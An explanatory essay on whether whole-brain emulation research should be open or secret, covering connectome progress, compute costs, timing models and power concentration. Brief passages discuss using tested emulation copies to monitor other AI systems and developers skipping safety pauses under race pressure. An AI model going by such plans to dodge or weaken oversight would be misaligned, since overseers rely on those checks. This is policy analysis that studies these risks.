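# Open or secret development of whole-brain emulation: computer security, property rights and state control

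## What a brain emulation is, and what could be published or kept secret

A whole-brain emulation (an emulation, for short) would be a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. It would have the owner's memories and opinions and, given some means of input and output, could carry on the owner's work. No one has built a human emulation, but there is already a policy literature on the idea because an emulation would also be software. Whoever held the stored data could copy it, run many copies at once, speed them up or alter them. One question in that literature is whether the world would be safer if researchers published the science, code and data behind emulation or kept them secret. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg tentatively argued for publishing, on the condition that people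 can secure the computers on which emulations run.

A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation must match them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The report leaves aside whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality, but the safety debate can't, because much of what people fear from a stolen emulation file depends on the emulation being a person.

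### The scan, and why it is not enough

Building an emulation would take a scan of the brain, a model of how neurons compute and change, and enough computing power to run the emulation.

A scan measures the structure of one brain, and the methods that can resolve single synapses (the connections between neurons) destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and preserves chemical labels that electron microscopy mostly misses.

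Those labels matter because a connectome is only part of a working model. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault lists what it lacks: the current that a synapse passes, the synapse's exact strength and delay, and the electrical properties of the neurons. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) that two synapses can look alike but behave differently, and that many different settings of the hidden quantities will produce the same recorded activity. They want to train a machine-learning system to turn molecular images of tissue into the numbers that a simulator needs. The training would require tissue that researchers have imaged in molecular detail and tested while it was alive, across hundreds of kinds of synapse and cell. No standard dataset of this kind exists.

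*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes an untrained network of 172,433 cells, built from the connectome of one female fruit fly with parameters from an earlier model. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump through a motor neuron. In the network, the signal did not reach the motor neuron. The two cells share only 13 chemical synapses, and the connectome omits the electrical junction that also connects them in the animal. When the team added a stand-in for that junction by hand, the motor neuron fired. Another cell, which damps activity in the fly's centre for smell and memory, increased it in the network because software had misidentified the cell's chemical transmitter from the images. An odour activated 68% of the principal cells in that centre, compared with 5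 to 10% in a real fly, until the team cut one class of synapse to about a seventh of its strength.

An emulation must also be able to learn. A scan records the brain at one instant, but the synapses of a living brain change over seconds, days and years, and an emulation that could not form new memories would be a poor copy of the person. The model therefore needs rules for how synapses change as well as a wiring diagram. If those rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might talk sensibly for a few minutes and then gradually become less like the person who was scanned, which would be hard to detect in a short test.

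### Where the work stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table shows the state of research on the five animals they cover, with the fly and zebrafish entries updated to 2026.

| Animal | Wiring | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*, 302 neurons) | About ten maps of the whole nervous system | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
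| Adult fruit fly | Complete maps of brain and nerve cord, one male and one female | Feeding and grooming circuits; finding the source of an odour |
| Zebrafish larva | Images of whole brains; a fully proofread map is still to come | Eye control; the swimming response to a moving scene |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
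| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale networks of simplified neurons, as a test of the machines |

Most recent progress has been in mapping the fruit fly's neurons. In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton published the map of the female fly, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reported. The map of the male, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, followed in a journal in September. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), two of the Google researchers behind the male map, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. They also say that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach.

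More behaviour follows from such a map than a sceptic might have guessed. Minnick and colleagues put their network into a simulated fly body and placed it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. It reached 95% of the sources. A network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had shuffled partners reached 18%, and the original leg commands, replayed with the senses switched off, reached 2%. The measured wiring clearly contributes to the behaviour. But the team wrote two fixed rules to connect the network to the body. One converts smells and looming shapes into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other converts the firing of leg neurons into a gait. The team also tested the network without the body, on 15 pathways whose function in the fly is known, and seven met the criteria it had set beforehand. Even among those seven, one has the wrong effect in the simulated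 body. Stimulating a certain steering neuron turns the body away from the neuron's side, while a real fly turns towards it.

The worm is the more sobering case. Its first connectome dates from 1986, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a leading worm model, BAAIWorm, as covering one regime of behaviour rather than the whole nervous system. Mineault also says plainly that "we have not uploaded flies".

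For humans, nearly all the data is missing. The largest sample imaged at the resolution of single synapses contains about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully proofread 104. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Recordings of living brains are even less advanced. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the most recorded in a mouse is about a million, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They therefore plan to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and apply this to large brains, where they can measure only structure. This may work, but nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation must include (hormones, glial cells and electrical junctions are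 candidates), and the field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful.

### What one emulation would cost to run

Zanichelli and colleagues think memory and the links between chips limit the emulation of a mammal-sized brain more than raw processing speed does. A back-of-envelope estimate posted on an online forum in 2026, based on one of their reference cases, is that emulating one human brain in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to the H100, an Nvidia processor common in AI data centres. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to about five times the speed of a living brain.

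This is a rough figure, and its author worked it out with the help of a language model. It rests on these assumptions:

1. Each neuron consists of five electrical compartments. Simpler neurons would cost much less, and molecular detail would cost much more.
2. The program spends effort on a synapse only when a signal arrives there, and it uses low-precision arithmetic.
3. The state of all the synapses, 3 to 5 petabytes, has to sit in memory the whole time, at 80 gigabytes per chip.

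The third assumption does not quite fit the estimated number of chips. Dividing 3 to 5 petabytes by 80 gigabytes gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so most of the stated range depends on compressing the data by methods that are, by the estimate's own account, poorly grounded. Newer chips hold more (288 gigabytes in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra), so fewer would be needed, though each costs more.

The need to coordinate the chips limits the program's speed. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and at each step every chip must wait for all the others. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds per step. Running at five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication, but running at ten times real time allows only 10, which is too short even for the neuron calculations. But a 2024 simulation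 of 86 billion much simpler neurons, on 14,000 graphics processors, ran about 120 times slower than real time.

The amount of computing power an emulation needs affects the politics. If the first emulation needs a large data centre to itself, few people could run even one, let alone many. The forum estimate uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which together would run about 2,000 emulations. If the science instead arrives late, after chips have become far cheaper, there could be a hardware surplus when the first emulation is made, meaning enough spare computing power to run many or very fast copies at once.

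### Five things to open or close

"Open" and "secret" are too coarse as they stand, because a project has at least five different things to publish or withhold.

1. Scanning methods: the procedures for preserving, cutting and imaging tissue, and the software that traces neurons.
2. General brain data: connectomes, molecular maps and recordings that serve research and are not meant to reproduce a known person.
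3. Simulation software: the models of neurons and synapses, the code that runs them, and the code that connects them to a body.
4. One person's emulation file: the stored data from which someone could start, copy or restore that person's emulation.
5. Running copies: emulations in operation, of which one file could supply many. Openness here would mean that outsiders may know that a copy exists and where it runs, or may inspect how its host (the owner or operator of the computer) treats it.

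A policy can make some of these public and keep others secret. In this debate, open development means publishing the methods, the general data and the software, which a project can do while keeping every personal file private. Surgeons similarly publish their techniques but keep their patients' records confidential. A company might do the reverse, keeping its scanner and code as trade secrets while listing every running copy on a public register. Restricted access is an intermediate option in which a project shares its methods, software or data only with approved people or institutions. These choices interact, since a stolen emulation file is less useful to a thief if the software that can run it is also secret.

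In humans, general data will be hard to separate from a personal file. Fly brains are much alike, as Mineault points out, so a map of one fly's brain serves reasonably well as a map of other flies' brains. In the mammalian cortex, learning accounts for more of the function. A complete human connectome would be both a research resource and a large part of its donor's emulation file. Anyone who promises to publish only general data will need a rule about how much of one person's emulation file the data may include.

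Fly brain data is now shared very openly. HHMI Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page* offers the male fly's images, synapses and annotations for download under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and commercially use the data if they credit the source. Users need an account and an access token to query the database from their own programs, according to HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset*, but the licence does not limit who may use the data. The map of the female brain and nerve cord is also under CC BY, according to the acknowledgements of *The cyborg fly* (2026).

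Openness also helped to produce an earlier map, of 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. The Princeton laboratories that lead FlyWire opened their automatic reconstruction to outsiders, and hundreds of people, including citizen scientists, helped to correct and label it. Mineault estimates that proofreading the first version took 33 person-years.

Companies have other incentives. Eon Systems, a start-up that hopes to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human, announced in March 2026 that it had connected a fly-brain model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had published the code for the brain model, which followed an already published paper, but had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body.

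Once a laboratory publishes its data, it has little control over how others use them. Within days of the September announcement of the male fly map, people on social media posted demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the builders had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself hardly mattered. The demonstrations did no harm, and Mineault welcomes the public interest. But anyone can now run as many copies of a fly model as they like and do anything to them, and no laboratory has had to decide whether to allow the same with an emulation of a person.

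### Four harms

Theft of a file means copying a person's emulation file without permission, which lets the thief run that person elsewhere. Theft of computing power means running emulations on someone else's machines, or taking processor time that existing emulations depend on. Tampering means that the host or an intruder changes a running copy's memories, perceptions, motives or speed without its consent. Seizure means that a state, or anyone else with enough force, takes physical control of the machines, along with the files and running copies on them.

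One act can involve several of these. Soldiers who take over a data centre may get both the files and the means of tampering. If running a single emulation takes tens of thousands of chips, a thief who has only the file still needs somewhere to run it, and so has a reason to steal computing power as well.

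## The case for open development

Eckersley and Sandberg finished *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* in 2013, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published it in April 2014. They concluded that open development makes the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They thought some arguments supported the first possibility, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

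They similarly concluded that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal.

Two possible states of computer security and two policies make four cases. The table's verdicts on openness are Eckersley and Sandberg's. The account of what would happen in each case is a reconstruction, drawing on a 2015 interview with Eckersley.

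| | Open development | Secret development |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computers | Many groups can build emulations, and each can protect its own files and machines. No group gets far ahead, and outsiders can check the code. Eckersley and Sandberg judge openness safer here. | One group has the technology, and its good security keeps out rivals and inspectors alike. It can hold its lead for a long time, and nobody outside sees how it treats its emulations. |
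| Insecure computers | Anyone who steals an emulation file can download the software that runs it, and can steal the computing power too. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness may be more dangerous here. | A thief needs the software as well as the file, and few people know how to use either. But the secrets sit on the same insecure computers, so a capable intruder may get everything. |

If computers are secure, secret development is dangerous because a monopolist benefits from that security as much as anyone does. If computers are insecure, the choice between open and secret development is closer than it looks. A thief could use the same weaknesses to copy an emulation file or unpublished code, so secrecy would probably only delay the technology's spread, and the value of that delay would depend on how people used the time.

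How confident someone must be in computer security before choosing openness depends on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with secrecy, openness does an amount of good G if computers turn out to be secure and an amount of harm H if they don't. If the probability of security is p, openness is the better bet when pG > (1 − p)H, which is equivalent to p > H/(G + H). So p must exceed one half if the good and harm are equal, and three quarters if the harm is three times the good. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the argument can support little more than a tentative recommendation.

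Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and worked mostly on encryption. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he considered it technically feasible to build computers that keep data encrypted throughout, but said that nobody did so because such systems are less convenient. So whether emulations will run on secure machines depends partly on how much inconvenience the builders will accept.

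### Why one group's lead could be so large

Most of the appeal of openness comes from a fear that only one group will have emulations. Eckersley explained in the interview why this would be worse than an ordinary monopoly. In Western societies today, power depends on leadership as well as wealth. A billionaire who leads badly will probably have an unsuccessful organisation, while a good manager from the middle class can found a company and become powerful. An emulation could make as many copies of itself as it had the resources to run. Because the copies would share its goal, it would have much less managing to do, and a thousand times the resources could give it a thousand times the capacity.

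A human organisation whose budget suddenly rises a thousandfold has to find people, train them and check that they are working for the organisation and not for themselves. Some of them will refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist, which is one of the limits on what a leader can do. A leader who staffed the organisation with copies of themselves would largely escape this limit.

Sandberg makes the economic side of this argument in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, which discusses the economist's book about a society of emulations. He calls copyable human capital "economic plutonium" because capital turns almost directly into labour, so the profits from one set of workers can immediately pay for more.

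A thousandfold return is probably the upper end. Two copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and each might want the processor time that the other is using. A thousand copies of a lawyer also all have the same skills until some of them retrain. But a leader who wanted to seize power would only need loyal copies in the jobs where disloyalty matters most, such as guarding the machines and handling the money.

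No one could do this at present prices either. At the forum estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running one copy all year would cost $175 million to $700 million, and running a thousand would cost $175 billion to $700 billion. The worry is that one group might still have the technology to itself after the price has fallen a long way.

Openness is meant to prevent that by giving many groups the same power to multiply at about the same time. In the interview, Eckersley made this argument about AI. Most AI development happened privately at large companies, and he thought opening it up might stop a small group from consolidating power, though that benefit would have to be weighed against any downsides. The argument also applies to emulation, but his own thousandfold claim weakens it. Anyone can copy published software, but they still need machines to run it on. If capacity rises in proportion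 to computing power, then once everybody has the software, whoever owns the most chips will have the most workers. Openness would remove a lead in knowledge but not a lead in hardware. Groups would still start far from equal, but this may be an improvement, since several companies and states own large data centres, while a secret project might be under one party's control.

Several of the risks from emulation that Eckersley listed, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's notes, get worse as the number of independent groups grows. Competition could select for emulations that work all the time and never play, or for aggressive ones. Even without violence, the type that copies itself most could end up owning everything. Groups that feared one another might attack first. But he also listed the risk that someone with a dangerous personality, such as a sociopath, would gain power through emulation,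 and that person would do far more damage as the technology's sole owner than as one of fifty. Whether openness is safer on balance depends on whether fifty owners could agree on rules before selection had gone far. Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for openness seems to require some optimism about such an agreement, as well as about computer security.

### Earlier arrival and slower computers

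Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded that emulation is safer if it comes sooner. Processors would be slower then, so the first emulations would be fewer or slower and would change society more gradually. People would have time to notice problems and change laws while emulations were still rare. This argument supports open development if openness makes emulation arrive sooner.

Sandberg built a simulation of when emulation might arrive, which he describes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014). A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times over and counts the results. Each of his 100,000 runs worked roughly as follows:

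1. Draw a level of biological detail, centred on detailed models of neurons' electrical behaviour, and work out how much computing power an emulation at that level needs.
2. Draw a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a curve for future computing power per dollar from resampled historical data, with growth that eventually levels off, and find the year in which the budget buys enough.
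4. Draw a date within 30 years for the start of serious research on scanning whole brains. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, give or take ten. The date at which neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives then.

In the runs where emulation arrived, it did so by 2064 in half of them and before 2040 in only 2.4%. The table gives the main results and those from two other ways of projecting computing power.

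| Projection of computing power | Median arrival | Runs in which hardware never suffices | What arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, growth levels off | 2064 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Alternative data, growth levels off | 2059 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | None | Usually hardware |

The exponential curve gives the latest date for reaching what an emulation needs, even though it assumes unlimited growth, because it follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000.

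Whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrives last matters a great deal for safety. Sandberg measures the hardware surplus by how many emulations a million dollars would run on the day the technology arrives, because that is roughly the price at which he thinks an emulation could compete with a human worker. If hardware arrives last, a million dollars would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one, since the project has only just become able to afford its computer. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, computers may have been good enough for decades. The number was below 1,000 in the densest half of his runs, but it reached several billion at what he calls the 25% percentile and 10^16 at the 10% percentile. In the most extreme runs, the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those runs, and says readers should treat the whole model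 "with a great deal of salt" because much of it combines his own guesses.

Still, the model's structure helps show how openness could affect timing. Publishing scanning methods and brain models would speed up scanning and neuroscience but barely affect the price of chips. If hardware arrives last, there is no hardware surplus, and openness doesn't change when emulation arrives. If the science arrives last, each year that openness saves brings emulation a year closer, until hardware becomes the limit. So openness would help in the scenarios where a surplus is the danger, but it would have to save a lot of time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, arriving ten years sooner divides the surplus by 32, but a billionfold surplus represents about 60 years of doublings.

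### What the growth of hardware has done to the argument

Computers have improved since 2013, and AI companies have bought enormous numbers of them, while brain scanning has lagged far behind. Sandberg capped his projects' spending on computing at $1 billion. The forum estimate puts a year's rent for the hardware to run one emulation below that cap, at a level of biological detail not far from the average he assumed. If the estimate is roughly right, a rich project could already pay for the hardware, and the hardware surplus has begun to build up before the science is ready. If an emulation needs molecular detail, the hardware may still be the last part to become available.

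If the estimate is right and computing power per dollar doubles every two years from now on, running one emulation for a year would cost $1 million sometime between 2041 and 2045. By 2064, the median date in Sandberg's main results, it would cost between about $330 and $1,300. If doubling takes four years, the cost would not fall to $1 million until sometime between 2056 and 2064. These are extrapolations from a rough starting point, but they change the argument. Earlier development is still better than later if the main fear is a sudden flood of emulations. But the first emulations are much less likely to be scarce and expensive, because that now requires either quick progress in neuroscience or a marked slowdown in chips.

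Eckersley considered the possibility that Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power for a given price, would end before neuroscientists know enough to run an emulation. Waiting would then add little to the surplus. But he thought engineers would probably still have other ways to improve computers, since a working human brain fits inside a head and uses much less power than a computer would.

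Eckersley also based the timing argument on speed, since a later emulation could run on faster processors and so think faster. This part of the argument looks weaker now, because the forum estimate puts the limit at about five times the speed of a living brain, however much the owner spends. For now, extra hardware would mostly let the owner run more copies.

### Whether openness would speed up the research

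Openness can only save time where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and much of the obstacle to scanning is money. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly says that scanning a human brain is feasible but "will always be a large physical undertaking".

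Proofreading makes up more than 95% of the mouse estimate, however, and open projects such as FlyWire have been good at sharing that work with outside helpers. Volunteers alone could not finish a mouse, though. At the rate per neuron that Mineault estimated for the first version of FlyWire's fly map, 70 million neurons would take about 16,600 person-years. Tracing software that makes fewer mistakes would help more, and published images with corrected tracings give everyone the material to train it. Openness also saves groups from paying twice for the same measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues released 24 datasets and a cost calculator with their 2025 report so that anyone planning a project can start from the same figures.

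Openness could also reduce investment. A company can raise money by promising to keep its methods proprietary, and the start-up Eon Systems withheld the new part of its fly demonstration. If investors would fund a mouse connectome only in return for exclusive rights, secrecy might produce one sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Openness would probably speed up tracing and modelling considerably but imaging only a little, so it would save the most time if neuroscience is the last requirement for emulation to be met.

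Some people doubt that saving time is good at all. *Whole brain emulation*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that emulation is itself a form of transformative AI, so research that brings it forward could be very dangerous, and that the same technology could help to build less safe kinds of AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, focuses on how partial emulations could help AI developers in this way. Eckersley, by contrast, told Open Philanthropy that promoting neuroscience aimed at emulation could reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence. They disagree partly about what the research would produce along the way, and the argument that sooner is safer holds only if those by-products are fairly harmless.

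The same guide offers some reassurance that society will have warning, because researchers will very probably emulate worms and other simple animals before humans. Sandberg's model suggests that the warning depends on whether hardware or neuroscience is ready last. If it is hardware, people will watch emulations of small animals work for years before anyone can afford a human one. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which the public has seen no progress and stopped paying attention. A secret project that made the breakthrough would then take others by surprise and have a large surplus of hardware. This risk seems a better reason for openness than any number of years saved, since published results on flies and mice would at least show outsiders that the remaining problems were being solved.

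### A larger first population

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer if people scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. They called this prediction weaker than the one about timing and more dependent on the scenario.

In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for *Scientific American*, Hanson says that builders of an emulation need to know only how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why the whole brain works. If scanning becomes routine before neuroscientists have this knowledge, thousands of people might have their brains preserved, scanned and stored. Once neuroscientists fill in what is missing, someone could start emulations of many of these people within a short time. If scanning comes last, the first successful scan produces a single emulation, and whoever holds the file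 can copy it before a second person is scanned. Sandberg's model also suggests that a few brains may then serve as templates for many emulations.

A population with thousands of originals would probably be safer than one with a single original, because it would not depend on one person's character. Open scanning methods would help, since many clinics and laboratories could then produce files. But this variety may not last. In the same interview, Hanson expects most emulations to descend from the few hundred humans who are most productive in an emulation economy. If he is right, competition would reduce thousands of originals to hundreds, through the selection that worried Eckersley. A few hundred originals are still much better than one, and variety might matter most during the transition.

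This advice is also in tension with the advice to hurry. If scanning comes before understanding, neuroscience arrives last, which in Sandberg's model is one way to get a very large hardware surplus and a sudden breakthrough. The world would then have many originals and enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies of any of them. Getting the larger population without the surplus would require neuroscience to follow soon after scanning. Publishing molecular data and models of neurons would help with that more than publishing scanner designs.

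### What outsiders could check, and what they could see

Published code lets outsiders find a project's mistakes. Mineault, for instance, could check the September fly demonstrations only where he found their source code. In a human emulation, an undetected mistake might leave someone with a damaged memory, and a company that needs to reassure its customers would have a reason not to search thoroughly for such mistakes.

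Outside pressure can also improve security. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that the share of email providers encrypting the mail they sent to one another rose from about a third before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013 to about two thirds a year later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had published scorecards showing which providers encrypted properly, and engineers at three or four of the twenty largest thanked it for helping them persuade their employers. Much of the change was presumably due to Snowden's leaks, and Eckersley was describing his own organisation's campaign. But the example suggests that openness could make computers more secure, so the rows and columns of the four-case table should not be treated as independent.

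Detecting the abuse of emulations is harder. If a host publishes its software, outsiders learn what the software can do, but not how many copies of a person the host is running or what it does to them. For that they would need a register of running copies or a right of inspection. Eckersley proposed something similar for military drones, suggesting that the United States could report how many it has, what it uses them for, how many carry weapons and what the armed ones attack. He had little faith in oversight behind closed doors. In his view, the court that supervises the National Security Agency's surveillance had largely served as a rubber stamp, and before Snowden's leaks the public could not read its judgments. A secret review board for a secret emulation project might be no more effective.

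The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes emulation research, makes the most confident claim that misuse would be visible. Writing on its behalf, Wong (2024) argues in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* that the early stages of emulation will be open-source and closely watched by the best people in the field. Wong adds that anyone who wanted to use emulations for harm would need time and would probably lose interest. Copying would not make such a person cleverer, because if one copy learned nuclear physics, the others still wouldn't know it. According to Wong, anyone determined enough to continue would be noticed because of their extraordinary power consumption and suspicious hardware purchases.

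The points about psychology leave out the fact that an emulation is a file. If one copy learns nuclear physics, its owner can save it and start a hundred more that already know the subject. If a copy gets bored with a plot, the owner can restore a version saved when it was still keen.

The prediction of openness holds for much of today's fly research, but it depends on what projects choose to do, and Eon's choice shows that companies may choose differently. Power consumption is a better safeguard, at least at first, and it works against secret projects as well as open ones. A group that filled a warehouse with 20,000 chips would have trouble hiding it from its electricity supplier. But many buildings are now full of such chips, and their power use doesn't show whether they are running an emulation or a language model. Wong makes an exception for the few very large data centres, which he says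 are constantly monitored. Those are the places where someone could most easily run many copies, but the operator or the state may be doing the monitoring, and either could be the one misusing them.

Power use would also become a weaker sign of emulation over time. In Sandberg's model, most emulations need far more energy than a living brain when they first arrive, and some need more than the world's electricity production. But if the necessary neuroscience arrives late, decades of improvement in computing efficiency reduce the requirement to very little. These scenarios also have the largest hardware surplus, so high power use would give the least warning when the most copies could be running.

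## The case for secrecy or restricted access

The case for secrecy rests largely on the fact that a project can publish secret emulation software at any time, but nobody can take it back once it is published, even if computers turn out to be impossible to secure. Bostrom raises this difference only in an endnote to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he says that starting out open could have an important opportunity cost if closed projects can open up more easily than open ones can close.

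The earlier rule for choosing openness, that the probability p of secure computers must exceed H/(G + H), assumes that the project decides now. The project may instead be able to keep the software secret until people know whether computers are secure, and publish only if they are. Publishing at once is worth pG − (1 − p)H on average, while waiting is worth pG − D, where D is the loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better whenever D is less than (1 − p)H. For example, if p is 80% and the good and the harm are equal, the earlier rule supports openness, but waiting is better unless the loss from the delay is more than a fifth of the harm.

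The delay might well do that much harm, because the hardware surplus could grow in the meantime and people might learn little about security. The calculation also assumes that the work will stay secret and that owners used to a monopoly will give it up.

### What open software would let people do

With open software, anyone who has a person's emulation file and enough machines can run that person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an owner could get the most work out of one file. The owner saves the emulation when it is rested and concentrating, starts a fresh copy from that save for each short job, and deletes the copy afterwards. For jobs of under an hour, this might multiply output severalfold, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies. The owner could also test teaching methods, or the simulated effects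 of drugs and brain surgery, on thousands or millions of copies and keep the few that improved. Shulman expects most changes to the brain itself to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

Shulman mainly has in mind emulations that would accept deletion for the sake of a shared cause, but a thief could treat an unwilling one the same way. He also expects the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of a firm's costs than software does now.

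A project that controls the software has some power to prevent this. It can refuse to supply any person or country that won't accept rules on copying and deletion. Once the software is public, only the law protects a running copy, and Bostrom points out that laws protecting digital minds could drive the work to places without such laws.

### What a careful project would do with its lead

A secret project could also have time to spare. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described how a project might use that time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) Salamon and Shulman did not argue for secrecy as such, but their plan works best for a project well ahead of its rivals, and publishing would give away most of that lead.

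Her example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before the runner-up. If the first developer of emulation had the same lead, and the hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of thinking time in which to design safety measures.

The preparations could begin before anyone had built an emulation. In the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon says that existing knowledge of human psychology would help a project choose whom to emulate and design institutions that gave the emulations reasons to behave well. The project could later test an emulation in staged situations, restart it from the same saved state and test it again. Shulman adds that the testers could watch the running software for signs of divided loyalty. They would keep a version that passed, give its copies narrow jobs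 and replace each copy after a short time, before experience changed its values. The copies could work on safe AGI and monitor less human-like AI systems.

The forum estimate, however, limits emulations to about five times the speed of a living brain, so they could do only twenty years of work in four. More copies would help with work that can be done in parallel, but experiments on tissue or new chips would not go any faster. Twenty years of careful work is still far better than having to release the first version that runs.

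Salamon was least certain that emulation could arrive before AGI, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI too. Human emulation is still so distant that it now looks unlikely to come first. 80,000 Hours warns that even if it did, people might still build more capable AI, and the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. A lead would still help a project deal with the dangers of emulation itself.

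More seriously, all this assumes that the project is benevolent. Shulman says a ruler with an unlimited supply of loyal copies could assign a copy to watch each resident, and could use the copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. Secrecy adds to the danger because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a project was benevolent, and they would have little power to stop a bad one.

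### How much of the argument about AI carries over

Bostrom, writing about AI, separates the near-term effects of openness from the long-term ones. In the near term, publishing existing code and ideas lets more people use them at little cost, which he expects to be good on the whole. He worries about the period just before someone builds extremely advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be close together. If the leader then needs another six months to build and test a method of controlling its system, it can't pause without losing its lead, and in a large enough field somebody will carry on without any such method. The leader would also fall behind if it accepted a safety measure that made its system, say, a hundred times slower.

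The first step of this argument holds only partly for emulation. Bostrom says that once developers share their algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. The data for an emulation is a scan of a human brain, which few groups could afford to make, so publishing the software alone would not immediately produce a crowded race. The race would become closer if the project also published a complete human scan.

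Emulation developers would also need time to pause, though for a different reason than AI developers, who worry that their system will have goals nobody intended. The emulation of a decent, well-understood person should start with that person's motives, although 80,000 Hours cautions that they might not last in so strange an environment. But developers would still have to check that the copy is accurate, and mistakes in its rules for learning may show only gradually. Observing six months of an emulation's life would take six months at human speed, or about five weeks at five times that speed. A team with a rival two weeks behind would be tempted to skip the test.

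The point about costly safety measures applies almost unchanged to emulations, since Bostrom extends it to digital workers in general. Without global coordination, he expects owners to keep adding workers until an additional worker, working as hard as it can, earns no more than its electricity and hardware cost. An employer that lets its emulations rest, or asks their permission before copying them, would lose business to one that does neither. A project far ahead of its competitors could maintain such practices while its lead lasted.

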